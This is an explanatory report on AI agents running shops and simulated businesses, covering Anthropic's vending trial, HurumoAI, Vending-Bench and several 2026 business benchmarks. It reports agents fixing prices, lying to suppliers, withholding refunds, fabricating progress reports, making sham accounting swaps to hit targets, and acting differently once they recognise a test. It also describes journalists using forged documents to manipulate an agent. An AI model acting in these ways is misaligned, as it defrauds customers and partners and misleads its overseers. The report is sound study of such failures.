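Claudius became easier to persuade once about 70 journalists could message it. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, needed about 140 messages to persuade it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours when everything in the machine would be free. Another journalist then convinced it that charging for goods at any time broke company policy, and prices dropped to zero. It later ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation. The console costs several times the $80 limit, so a person must have approved that order unless someone had raised the limit.

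Cash ended the giveaway. Long replied with forged documents in which the company's board suspended Cash's authority and halted all for-profit sales. Cash resisted at first but then gave in, and everything was free again. A human manager would probably have called a board member to check the documents before complying.

Toohey (2025) writes in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* that Claudius ended the three weeks more than $1,000 in the red. Wilkins says it was about $1,000 in debt, which would mean it had also lost its starting $1,000. Neither gives separate results for the two set-ups, so it is unclear how much money Cash saved, if any. But the forged documents show that a manager with the power to stop bad decisions helps little if customers can persuade it not to use that power.

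Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for weaknesses, called the trial "enormous progress". He may have been comparing it with phase one, when Claudius had no manager, but the shop still gave away stock and was a long way from running on its own.

### A start-up staffed by agents

In summer 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI, a start-up staffed almost entirely by AI agents, and documented it in *Wired* and in the second season of his podcast *Shell Game*. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that an agent called Kyle ran the company with Ratliff, while others served as chief technology officer, head of sales and marketing, head of human resources and junior sales associate. The agents' main task was to create an app.

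Ratliff had hoped the agents might build the company by themselves. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he explained that they did nothing until an email, message or calendar alert triggered them. Once several were talking, each reply triggered the next, and they could continue until the account ran out of credit. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged over 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 before he stopped them. He later limited how many times each agent could contribute to a conversation.

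The agents' made-up claims also lasted beyond a single conversation, because each agent had a memory document that recorded what it had done and said. Kyle once claimed to have studied at Stanford, the claim went into his document, and he repeated it whenever the subject came up. The chief technology officer reported a 40% improvement in the app's mobile performance, although nobody had worked on it. Ratliff estimated in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. If a decision relies on five reports, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that all five are true is 59%.

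The agents also managed a human poorly. Ratliff hired a human intern, Julia, supervised by Megan, the agent in charge of sales and marketing. The agents gave Julia tasks and then forgot about them. The head of human resources sent her 11 messages in one minute. Megan fired her by voicemail, then wrote to her as if she still worked there.

Under a tight structure, the agents built a working prototype of Sloth Surf within three months. The app browses the web for people who are tempted to procrastinate and emails them a summary. Ratliff wrote none of the code, and he said that thousands of people use the app. But after almost a year, the company had not earned or raised any money.

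Ratliff's experience suggests that the agents were better suited to repetitive jobs than to ones that needed judgment. Kyle could find hundreds of investors, put their details in a spreadsheet and email each of them a pitch in about 15 minutes, and one wrong address did not affect the rest. Using the agents to handle product suggestions from the public took Ratliff more time than doing it himself would have, because they tended to act on a suggestion without checking whether it was a good idea.

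He also noted that Anthropic has not published the shop agents' full instructions, and that small changes in wording can send a conversation in a very different direction. Ratliff's own agents kept talking about start-ups unless he added something philosophical to their instructions. Cash's talk of transcendence may therefore be partly due to its instructions. However, Ratliff's agents talked for an hour at most, while Cash and Claudius sometimes continued all night.

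### One agent or several

None of these businesses compared one agent with several on the same work under equal conditions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for shorter tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models and six tests. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team. In one, a coordinating agent divided up the work and combined the results, much as a manager would. In another, the agents worked separately, and software combined their answers without checking them. In the other two, the agents discussed the work with each other, with or without a coordinator. Every arrangement had the same tools and an equal computing budget.

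| Task | Success with one agent | Success with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second searches the company's filings and a third studies the effect on operations, giving the coordinator three useful reports to combine. A typical planning task, by contrast, is to build a wall from blocks the player already has. A single agent can look up the recipe and move the blocks. The team of agents split the recipe, inventory and building among three agents, although the first two jobs needed almost no work, and used much of its budget on messages.

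Across all the tests and kinds of team, using several agents instead of one lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. Teams tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and the agents' messages still used as many tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams with a coordinator need nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. A business could give a team a larger budget to cover this, but it would have to earn the money back.

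The study reports that separate, unchecked agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that a coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the agents' logs. The share of failed tasks rose far less, by a factor of about 1.2, from 53.4% with one agent to 63.0% with unchecked agents.

Other research also gives little support to the idea that more agents are generally better. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises an analysis of seven popular systems for running agent teams, which often performed little better than a single agent. Teams commonly failed because roles were unclear, agents did not pass on information, or finished work was checked badly, and better instructions alone did not fix these problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that a single agent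 with the same tools and information often does as well as a team for much less money. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that working together reduced performance even when two models tackled tasks that each could solve alone.

Small gains may also be noise. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for a shop and found that set-ups that should have performed equally differed by −3 to +18 percentage points. If a company adds an AI manager and its success rate rises by ten points, the rise could be due to chance.

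Using different models might reduce the problem of shared blind spots, but the team still has to recognise which answer is right. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) tested a group of four models from different companies on difficult science questions. At least one of them had the correct answer 95.5% of the time, but the group chose it only 87.4% of the time. In almost a third of the group's errors, two or more models had been right.

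A hierarchy therefore seems most useful when the manager can divide the work into independent parts and check the results against evidence the workers did not supply, as with the price checks and Clothius's separate product line. It is likely to multiply errors when each step builds on the last, or when the manager turns a subordinate's unchecked account into an instruction for everyone else, as with Cash's approvals.

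By 2026, with newer models, Cash and Claudius had moved closer to a division of labour. The founders told Latent Space that Cash now developed new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled everyday requests. Claudius was also less likely to quote too low a price, so it needed less supervision. But both agents could now buy goods from Amazon themselves, and they did not always know what the other was doing. Once, Cash told Claudius to leave a purchase to it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message only after placing the order. Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored instructions.

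## November 2025 to 2026: higher scores, price-fixing and deception in simulated markets

In the office shops, customers did much of the cheating, with forged documents and copied profiles. Andon Labs drew on that experience for *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder simulation released in November 2025, in which suppliers can cheat too. The top score has since tripled. Some agents have also lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and agreed with competitors to keep prices high.

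### A full year with dishonest suppliers

The $500 starting balance and the $2 daily fee are the same as in the first version, but a run now lasts a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, instead of stopping after 2,000. Andon Labs scores each model by its final bank balance, usually averaged over five runs.

Most of the new difficulty comes from the suppliers. Some quote unreasonable prices, or agree to a deal and then try to switch to a worse one. Even honest suppliers charge as much as they can. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. To help the agents cope, Andon Labs gave them better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

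Small savings on each item add up over a year. If an agent sells 20 drinks a day at $2.50 and pays $1.50 for each, its gross profit for the year is $7,300. If it bargains the supplier down to $1, it makes $10,950 from the same sales. Andon Labs found that the best models get good prices, by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers, and use their tools at a steady rate all year.

### A quarter of what good play could earn

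Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, based on what the simulation allows rather than on a human player's result. The table shows how close successive leading models have come.

| Date | Model | Mean final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
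| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| By mid-November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

The last score comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Some of the increases are too small to mean much with so few runs. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of more than $1,000 on either side of each score. The overall rise is much clearer. In September, Andon Labs' trend line through the record-holders was rising by $822 a month.

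The scores are simulated balances and don't include the real cost of running the models. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a run costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol averaged $14,428, which was $1,087 less than Astra. Subtracting the cost of a run from each model's average would reduce Astra's lead to about $380.

Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did much worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its vending machine mostly empty. It did better when Andon Labs reduced how much it reasoned before acting. The company hypothesizes that long reasoning filled the context window sooner, so the agent condensed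 its history more often and forgot more.

### Competing in Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email each other under pseudonyms, trade goods and cooperate, but each has its own score. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, which makes price wars likely. The agents also have a tool for reporting a competitor's unfair behaviour.

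One contest in July 2026 was between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

An agent might do both because all the agents gain from agreeing on a high price, but any one of them can gain more by breaking the agreement first. As a simplified example, suppose 30 people a day buy a bottle, always from the cheapest machine. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and makes a profit of $6.50. If Sol cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20. If the others retaliate until everyone charges $1.60, each makes only $1.

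An Arena balance depends on the opponents, so it is not comparable with a score from a solo run. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both give $11,182 as Opus 5's balance in this contest, but Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that it is the mean of the model's solo runs.

### Cartels, invented quotes and unpaid refunds

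Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026. In Arena, it coordinated prices with its competitors. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" when bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs also found that it promised customers refunds it did not give and lied to suppliers during negotiations. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, behaved similarly, and Andon Labs saw these Claude models use their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

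OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Arena without such tactics, and the competing prices it cited to suppliers were real. But Opus 4.7 had earned more when each model ran without competitors, with $10,937 against GPT-5.5's $7,524.

In June, Andon Labs ran five Arena games between GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs then tested the two Claude models in other internal business simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents,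 but the share of its emails that were about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. By Andon Labs' count, it broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The technology site TechFeed reports that in one case Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved one.

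The 11 broken agreements show that other agents could not rely on Opus 5, but they are a poor measure of harm to customers, who pay less when one member of a cartel undercuts the others.

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1 for sodas. It was paying $1.35, and its current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as the prices from months of past purchases.

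GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and competitors, refused most refunds, and wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments.

With the invented soda price, Opus 5.5 could have saved 35 cents a can, so lying can save an agent money in a single negotiation. It is much less clear that misconduct explains the high scores. GPT-6 Astra made $15,515 without telling a lie that Andon Labs could find. Fable 5 came last in the Arena games in which it proposed all the cartels. Grok 4.7, which lied to competitors as well as suppliers, earned the least when it competed with GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5.

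### Instructions to make money

The agents' instructions rewarded this behaviour. Vending-Bench 2 instructs agents to maximise profits and states that only their final bank balance counts. An agent with no other aim has little reason to pay a refund it can avoid. Critics of the test have also pointed to a line telling the agent to "do whatever it takes".

But models given the same goal behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude and wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. By Andon Labs' count, Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time, though it did lie to suppliers. The instructions may have encouraged collusion, but they cannot explain why one model colluded and another did not. Running the same model with and without an instruction to obey the law would better show how much the wording matters.

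Models have also colluded in auctions. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes an experiment with eight-round auctions in which every bidder was a language model and could message the others. Nothing in the prompts suggested collusion, but all the models used the messages to negotiate and enforce price agreements.

### Knowing that the shop is not real

Many of the agents realised that they were in a simulation. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 did, and Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist, told the broadcaster that today's models understand their situation well, including when they are being tested. This weakens the evidence of misconduct, because people can bluff in board games and be honest elsewhere, and a model that lies to a simulated wholesaler hurts nobody. Fable 5 used this reasoning when it considered skipping a payment to a customer because customers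 were "part of the simulation anyway".

Petersson objects that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. An agent that mistakes a real shop for a test might withhold a customer's refund. Fable 5's reasoning also shows that it did not think a simulation excused everything. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement called "market stabilization".

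Awareness does not always lead to worse behaviour. In two cases, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what the simulation would penalise. It once declined to collude because doing so was risky and "probably against the rules". Another time, it considered whether another agent might report it, decided that the rules did not forbid coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the published paper on the benchmark, including that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. 新智元 reports that the model suspected a set-up when a supplier failed, and that it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more than others for the same goods. It ended with $9,628, in twelfth place. Andon Labs thinks this caution was only part of the reason, because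 the model was also weak at bargaining and remembering. Still, its score partly reflects its beliefs about the test, and it might behave better or worse in a real shop.

In 2025, the agents running the office machines mostly made things up to satisfy someone's request, whereas the agents in these simulations often lied to gain money. Dealing with real people could explain the difference, but the simulations also used newer models and emphasized profit more.

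### Training that rewards winning

Andon Labs suspects that the models learned some of this behaviour in training. Developers often train agents by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever led to a high score. Suppose a task rewards agents for buying stock cheaply but does not check whether the rival quotes they cite are real. An agent that invents a quote will sometimes get a better price, and training will then make it more likely to invent another. Andon Labs thinks models trained this way want to do what earned them rewards but do not want to think of themselves as bad, so they look for excuses.

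Fable 5's talk of "plausible deniability" fits this account, as does an apparent change in why Claude models behave well. Sonnet 4.5 appealed to ethics, while Opus 4.8 seemed to worry about penalties. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. It also warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

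These observations come from the models' behaviour and written reasoning, and Andon Labs did not vary the training to see what changed. Behaviour also varied between Claude models rather than steadily worsening. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7, Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 joined cartels but Opus 5.5 did not. Training probably accounts for some of these differences, but the part of training responsible cannot be identified from these results.

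### Ordinary business conduct

Some readers of Andon Labs' reports think the agents simply played well. People bluff in negotiations, and a competent human told to win this game might do the same. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, which is ruthless but not unusual in business. Sol's $2.14 drinks were good for customers, even if they were arguably unfair to the other agents.

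The defence works less well for the rest of the conduct. A buyer can push for a low price without falsely claiming to have paid one before. Promising a refund and keeping the money is fraud if the seller never meant to give it. Agreeing with competitors on a minimum price is illegal under the US Sherman Act, even if nobody keeps to the agreement. Human companies also form cartels, which is why countries have laws against them. An owner who puts an agent in charge of prices could be liable for an agreement they never saw.

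### Anthropic's lower deception score for Opus 5

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July 2026, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed gives Opus 5's overall score for misaligned behaviour as 2.3, better than the scores for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Less than a week later, Andon Labs published results in which Opus 5 invented supplier offers and broke agreements.

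Both can be right, because Anthropic's audits and Arena put the model in different situations. If an audit covers 100 situations and only one is a competitive market, a model that lies only in the market has a deception rate of 1%, while a model that lies in five of the other situations has a rate of 5%. But the first model will look worse to anyone who tests only markets.

A longer test is also more likely to catch a model lying. If a model lies in one message out of 500, a conversation in which it writes 20 messages has about a 4% chance of containing a lie. Over a simulated year in which it writes 4,000 messages, it would tell about eight lies. Anthropic also compared the model with its own earlier models, and a model can have the lowest rate among them and still deceive people when deception is profitable.

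The two companies may not count the same acts either. Andon Labs counts a broken promise to a fellow cartel member against a model in its tally of agreements, but an audit for deception might record only the week of silence afterwards. For a business that wants an agent to bargain with suppliers and set prices, Arena is the more relevant test, even though its customers and suppliers are simulated. Anthropic's broader score is a better guide to how often the model deceives people across many kinds of work.

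## 2026: harder business simulations and what they compare agents with

Andon Labs measured its vending agents against an estimate of good play. In 2026 several research groups built harder business simulations, and most also tested an alternative in the same market for comparison, such as a fixed set of rules, a program with inside information or a person. The choice of comparison greatly affects how well an agent appears to perform. For example, one agent's best run ended with 80% as much cash as a simple program, but less than 1% of an estimated maximum.

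### A software start-up for 500 days

That run comes from *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a test in which each agent manages NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions and starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and server capacity, and negotiates with large clients. It does this by writing and running Python code, which can also search 19 tables of company records. The score is the cash left after 500 simulated days, and a run ends early if cash falls below zero.

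Money spent on growth comes back slowly, if at all. Customers stay only while the product seems good enough for its price, and competitors keep raising the quality customers expect. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer this from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network. In the best run, by Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million.

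Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Four models went bankrupt every time. Only three models made money in any of their runs.

| Participant | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
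| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $0.08 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $0.04 million |
| Rule-based program | – | $15.76 million |

The three models that never went bankrupt lost between 63% and 96% of their starting cash even in their best runs. Two of the three profitable runs ended with plenty of cash but no customers. Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of the simulation, and Sol had lost all of its by day 420. Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week. The score counts only cash, so a buyer would probably pay more for Fable 5's company than the $1.3 million gap between Fable 5 and Sol suggests.

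The rule-based program followed a nearly fixed plan and beat every agent. It kept its prices fixed, targeted a single group of customers, and spent $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $750 a day advertising to it. It did no market research and never negotiated.

But the program had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it and kept the best, using the same random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's chance events) as in the agents' runs. It also always bought advertising on the most effective channel, which the agents had to discover for themselves. Its win therefore doesn't show that any simple rule would beat an agent, though it does show that patient investment in one group of customers could multiply the starting money by almost 16. Fable 5 came closest to this approach and spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups.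 Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs, spent 11%.

The scaffold also affected the results. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, two popular scaffolds for programming, both agents took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less.

### A supermarket and a program with inside information

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket using sales records from the early 1990s. The agent starts with 30,000 (the paper names no currency) and pays 600 a day in rent, or 108,000 over a 180-day run. It chooses among 96 products with five suppliers each, sets prices and fills 40 shelf spaces. Deliveries take time, food expires, and customers return bad goods.

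The comparison is a program that the paper calls an oracle. It works like this:

1. Before opening, it selects the two products in each of 20 categories that earned the most profit in the past.
2. Each day, it picks the highest-quality supplier for each product.
3. It sets the price that brought the best average profit in the sales records.
4. When stock runs low, it orders about six times the expected daily demand.

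The program reads each supplier's quality and each news event's effect directly from the simulator. The agents see only clues, such as return rates, customer ratings and the text of the news.

The oracle ended with a net worth of 131,510. The best of the seven models, GPT-5.5, ended with 24,351, or about 19% as much. This percentage understates the gap, because both started with 30,000. The oracle gained 101,510, while GPT-5.5 lost 5,649 and would have done better by keeping the money and never opening the shop.

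A model could keep its business open to the end without managing it well. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed open for all 180 days, while the other five models lasted between 58 and 130. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sold 164,417 items, more than GPT-5.5's 136,405, but finished with a net worth of 10,121, about a third of what it started with.

Much of the trouble came from choosing suppliers by price. Across all the models' runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6% of the products they ordered and the best one for 21.5%, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random among five suppliers. Customers returned 6.5% of what GPT-5.5 sold and 2.0% of what the oracle sold. GPT-5.5's prices were on average 18% away from the most profitable price in the records, while the oracle's were 2% away.

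The agents also neglected most of the shop's products. The oracle adjusted or reordered 38 products on an average day, and no agent in the selected runs managed more than eight. This was partly due to the tools. The oracle could loop through its list of products, but an agent needed a separate action to reprice each one, because the code it wrote could analyse the shop but not change prices or place orders.

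Zhang and colleagues stress that the oracle is not an optimal policy, so a better program could earn more than its 131,510. That figure is also an unfair target for an agent, which might be unable to reach it with ordinary information.

### What a best run hides

RetailBench reports only the longest-surviving run for each model. It tested most models with several agent designs, but GPT-5.5 with only one because of the cost. In CEO-Bench, Sol ranks second when models are compared by their best run, but two of its three runs went bankrupt around day 190. If those two count as zero, its average is $3.8 million.

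The problem is even clearer in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In its simulation, EnterpriseArena, the agent is chief financial officer of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash. Each month for 132 months, the agent can close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waits until it is nearly out of cash usually acts too late. If the company runs out of cash, it scores zero. If it survives, its score is mainly its cash plus five times its revenue in the final year.

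Han and colleagues tested 11 models, all from March 2026 or earlier, and report that 16% of runs survived. That figure seems to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived in half of its runs. Two other models show how misleading a best run can be:

| Model | Runs that survived | Mean score | Mean score of surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 of 5 | $78.8 million | $98.5 million |
| GLM-5 | 1 of 5 | $29.2 million | $146 million |

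The last column can be calculated from the others because failed runs score zero. GLM-5 would rank first by best run, although it bankrupted the company four times out of five. The much smaller Qwen model would be the better choice for almost any owner.

CEO-Bench, like AutoVend, used one seed for all its runs, so its results don't show how an agent would do if the market's random events were different. YC-Bench, another simulated start-up, tested 12 models with three seeds each.

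### Six firms in a coffee supply chain

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) has the agent deal with other agents, whereas in CEO-Bench and RetailBench it deals with formulas. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade with one another for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximise its own net income (revenue minus all costs in the simulation). The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. Each firm starts with $7,000.

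| Model running the roaster | Mean net income, three runs | Standard deviation | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $3,541 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $773 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $1,424 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $863 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $583 | 28% |
| Rule-based program | $3,163 | $3,475 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $869 | 23% |
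| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $24 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $1,021 | 8% |

The rule-based program used only information that the agents could see, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one in CEO-Bench. But the program's results varied so much that only the top two agents clearly beat it.

Sonnet 5.5 won largely by haggling. It offered farmers on average 15% less than their asking prices for unroasted coffee, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. The farmers rejected more of Sonnet 5.5's offers but then lowered their prices, and it paid about $4 a kilogram while the others paid $5 to $7.

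Most of this advantage came at the farmers' expense. Together they earned $3,100 in Sonnet 5.5's runs and between $5,000 and $13,000 in the other models' runs. All six firms combined earned $44,000 with Sonnet 5.5 as the roaster and $54,300 with Astra, so Sonnet 5.5 got the highest score by taking a larger share of a smaller total. The tactic would probably work less well in a bigger market, because these farmers had only two roasters to sell to.

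### Sham sales under a revenue target

Sugiura and colleagues tested whether agents under pressure to meet a target would inflate their accounts, as companies sometimes do. They told the agents running both roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue within 30 days or lose their position. They also told the agents that profit was irrelevant and that how to reach the target was "fully your decision". Astra ran one roaster and one of four models ran its rival.

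On the first day of one run, Astra proposed that it and its rival, Sonnet 5.5, swap their starting stock. Each would sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Both would record $30,000 in revenue, although each would still have 30 kilograms of coffee. Payment would be due in 90 days, long after the run ended, so no money would change hands. Sonnet 5.5 refused, writing that such revenue had "no real economic substance". When Astra ran both firms, the firms made a swap like this in every run.

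In a second experiment, the target was $8,000 of net income. This needed a different trick, based on the accounting rule that goods a firm buys count as an asset until it sells them, and only then as a cost. Two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. Each had paid about $7 for the kilogram it sold, so each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and kept the kilogram it bought on its books as a $12,000 asset. One of them then turned down real orders from both retailers because roasting would have used up the expensive kilogram first.

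The standard version of CoffeeBench blocks most of this by marking leftover stock down to recent market prices at the end of the run. The table shows how many runs out of three included a swap at an inflated price.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock not revalued | Income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
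| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instructions strongly affected the agents' behavior. In the ordinary 90-day runs, which had no revenue target, no tested agent messaged its rival. Adding one sentence to the revenue instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated swaps between two Astra agents. They then missed the target, averaging about $17,300 in revenue, and lost money by selling below cost.

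But Sonnet 5.5 faced the same target and threat, and it refused every time. As with the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a scheme between firms needs a willing partner, so a test of a single agent would miss it. Since Astra was always one of the two roasters, the experiment gives little evidence of how often other models would start such a scheme. Three runs per pairing are also too few to give reliable rates. Under real accounting standards, an auditor might not accept these sales as revenue.

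### People, rules and privileged programs

Two more tests add new baselines. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models run a cross-border shop, with products and supplier offers from the wholesale site Alibaba.com. Mean final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of runs lost money. Pan and colleagues also wrote trading programs that use only information available to the agents. The best program earned more than twice the best model's average. It continually updates its estimates of demand and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders.

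*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models against one another on running online stores for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425 on average. The best openly available model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, finished with ¥416,252. It comes from the same team at Alibaba as the test. The ranking doesn't show whether multiplying the money by 14 was hard in that market.

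The next table compares the best model in the other tests with each yardstick.

| Test | Yardstick | Best model as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Rule-based program, best of 24 versions | 80% |
| CEO-Bench | Estimated maximum of $2.2 billion | 0.6% |
| RetailBench | Program with hidden information | 19% |
| CoffeeBench | Rule-based program with public information | 503% |
| CoffeeBench | Estimated maximum of about $33,400 | 48% |
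| EnterpriseArena | Two finance professionals | 52% |
| Business Arena | Expert-designed program with public information | Under 50% |

The estimated maximums are the weakest basis for comparison, because nobody has shown that a player could reach them. For CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues added up the revenue from winning and keeping every available customer at the highest supportable price. They subtracted the costs and multiplied the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and other friction. A different allowance could easily have doubled the maximum.

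Comparing agents with a program that uses public information is a better test of whether the agents miss profits they could have found. The comparison is still not quite fair, because the people who wrote the program also built the simulation and knew how it worked.

Few simulations tested human players, though they are the natural comparison for anyone deciding whether to replace a manager with an agent. CEO-Bench, RetailBench and CoffeeBench had none. MerchantBench's human players did far better than its agents. EnterpriseArena had two human players, with more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience in company finance. Both kept the company running for all 132 months, and the published mean and spread imply that they scored about $131 million and $173 million. GLM-5's only run to last all 132 months scored between the two.

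Two players are a small sample, and these two may have known the simulation unusually well. Han and colleagues had two experts check the simulation's output for realism. The paper gives the same lengths of experience for these experts as for the players, so they may be the same people.

### What stronger agents do differently

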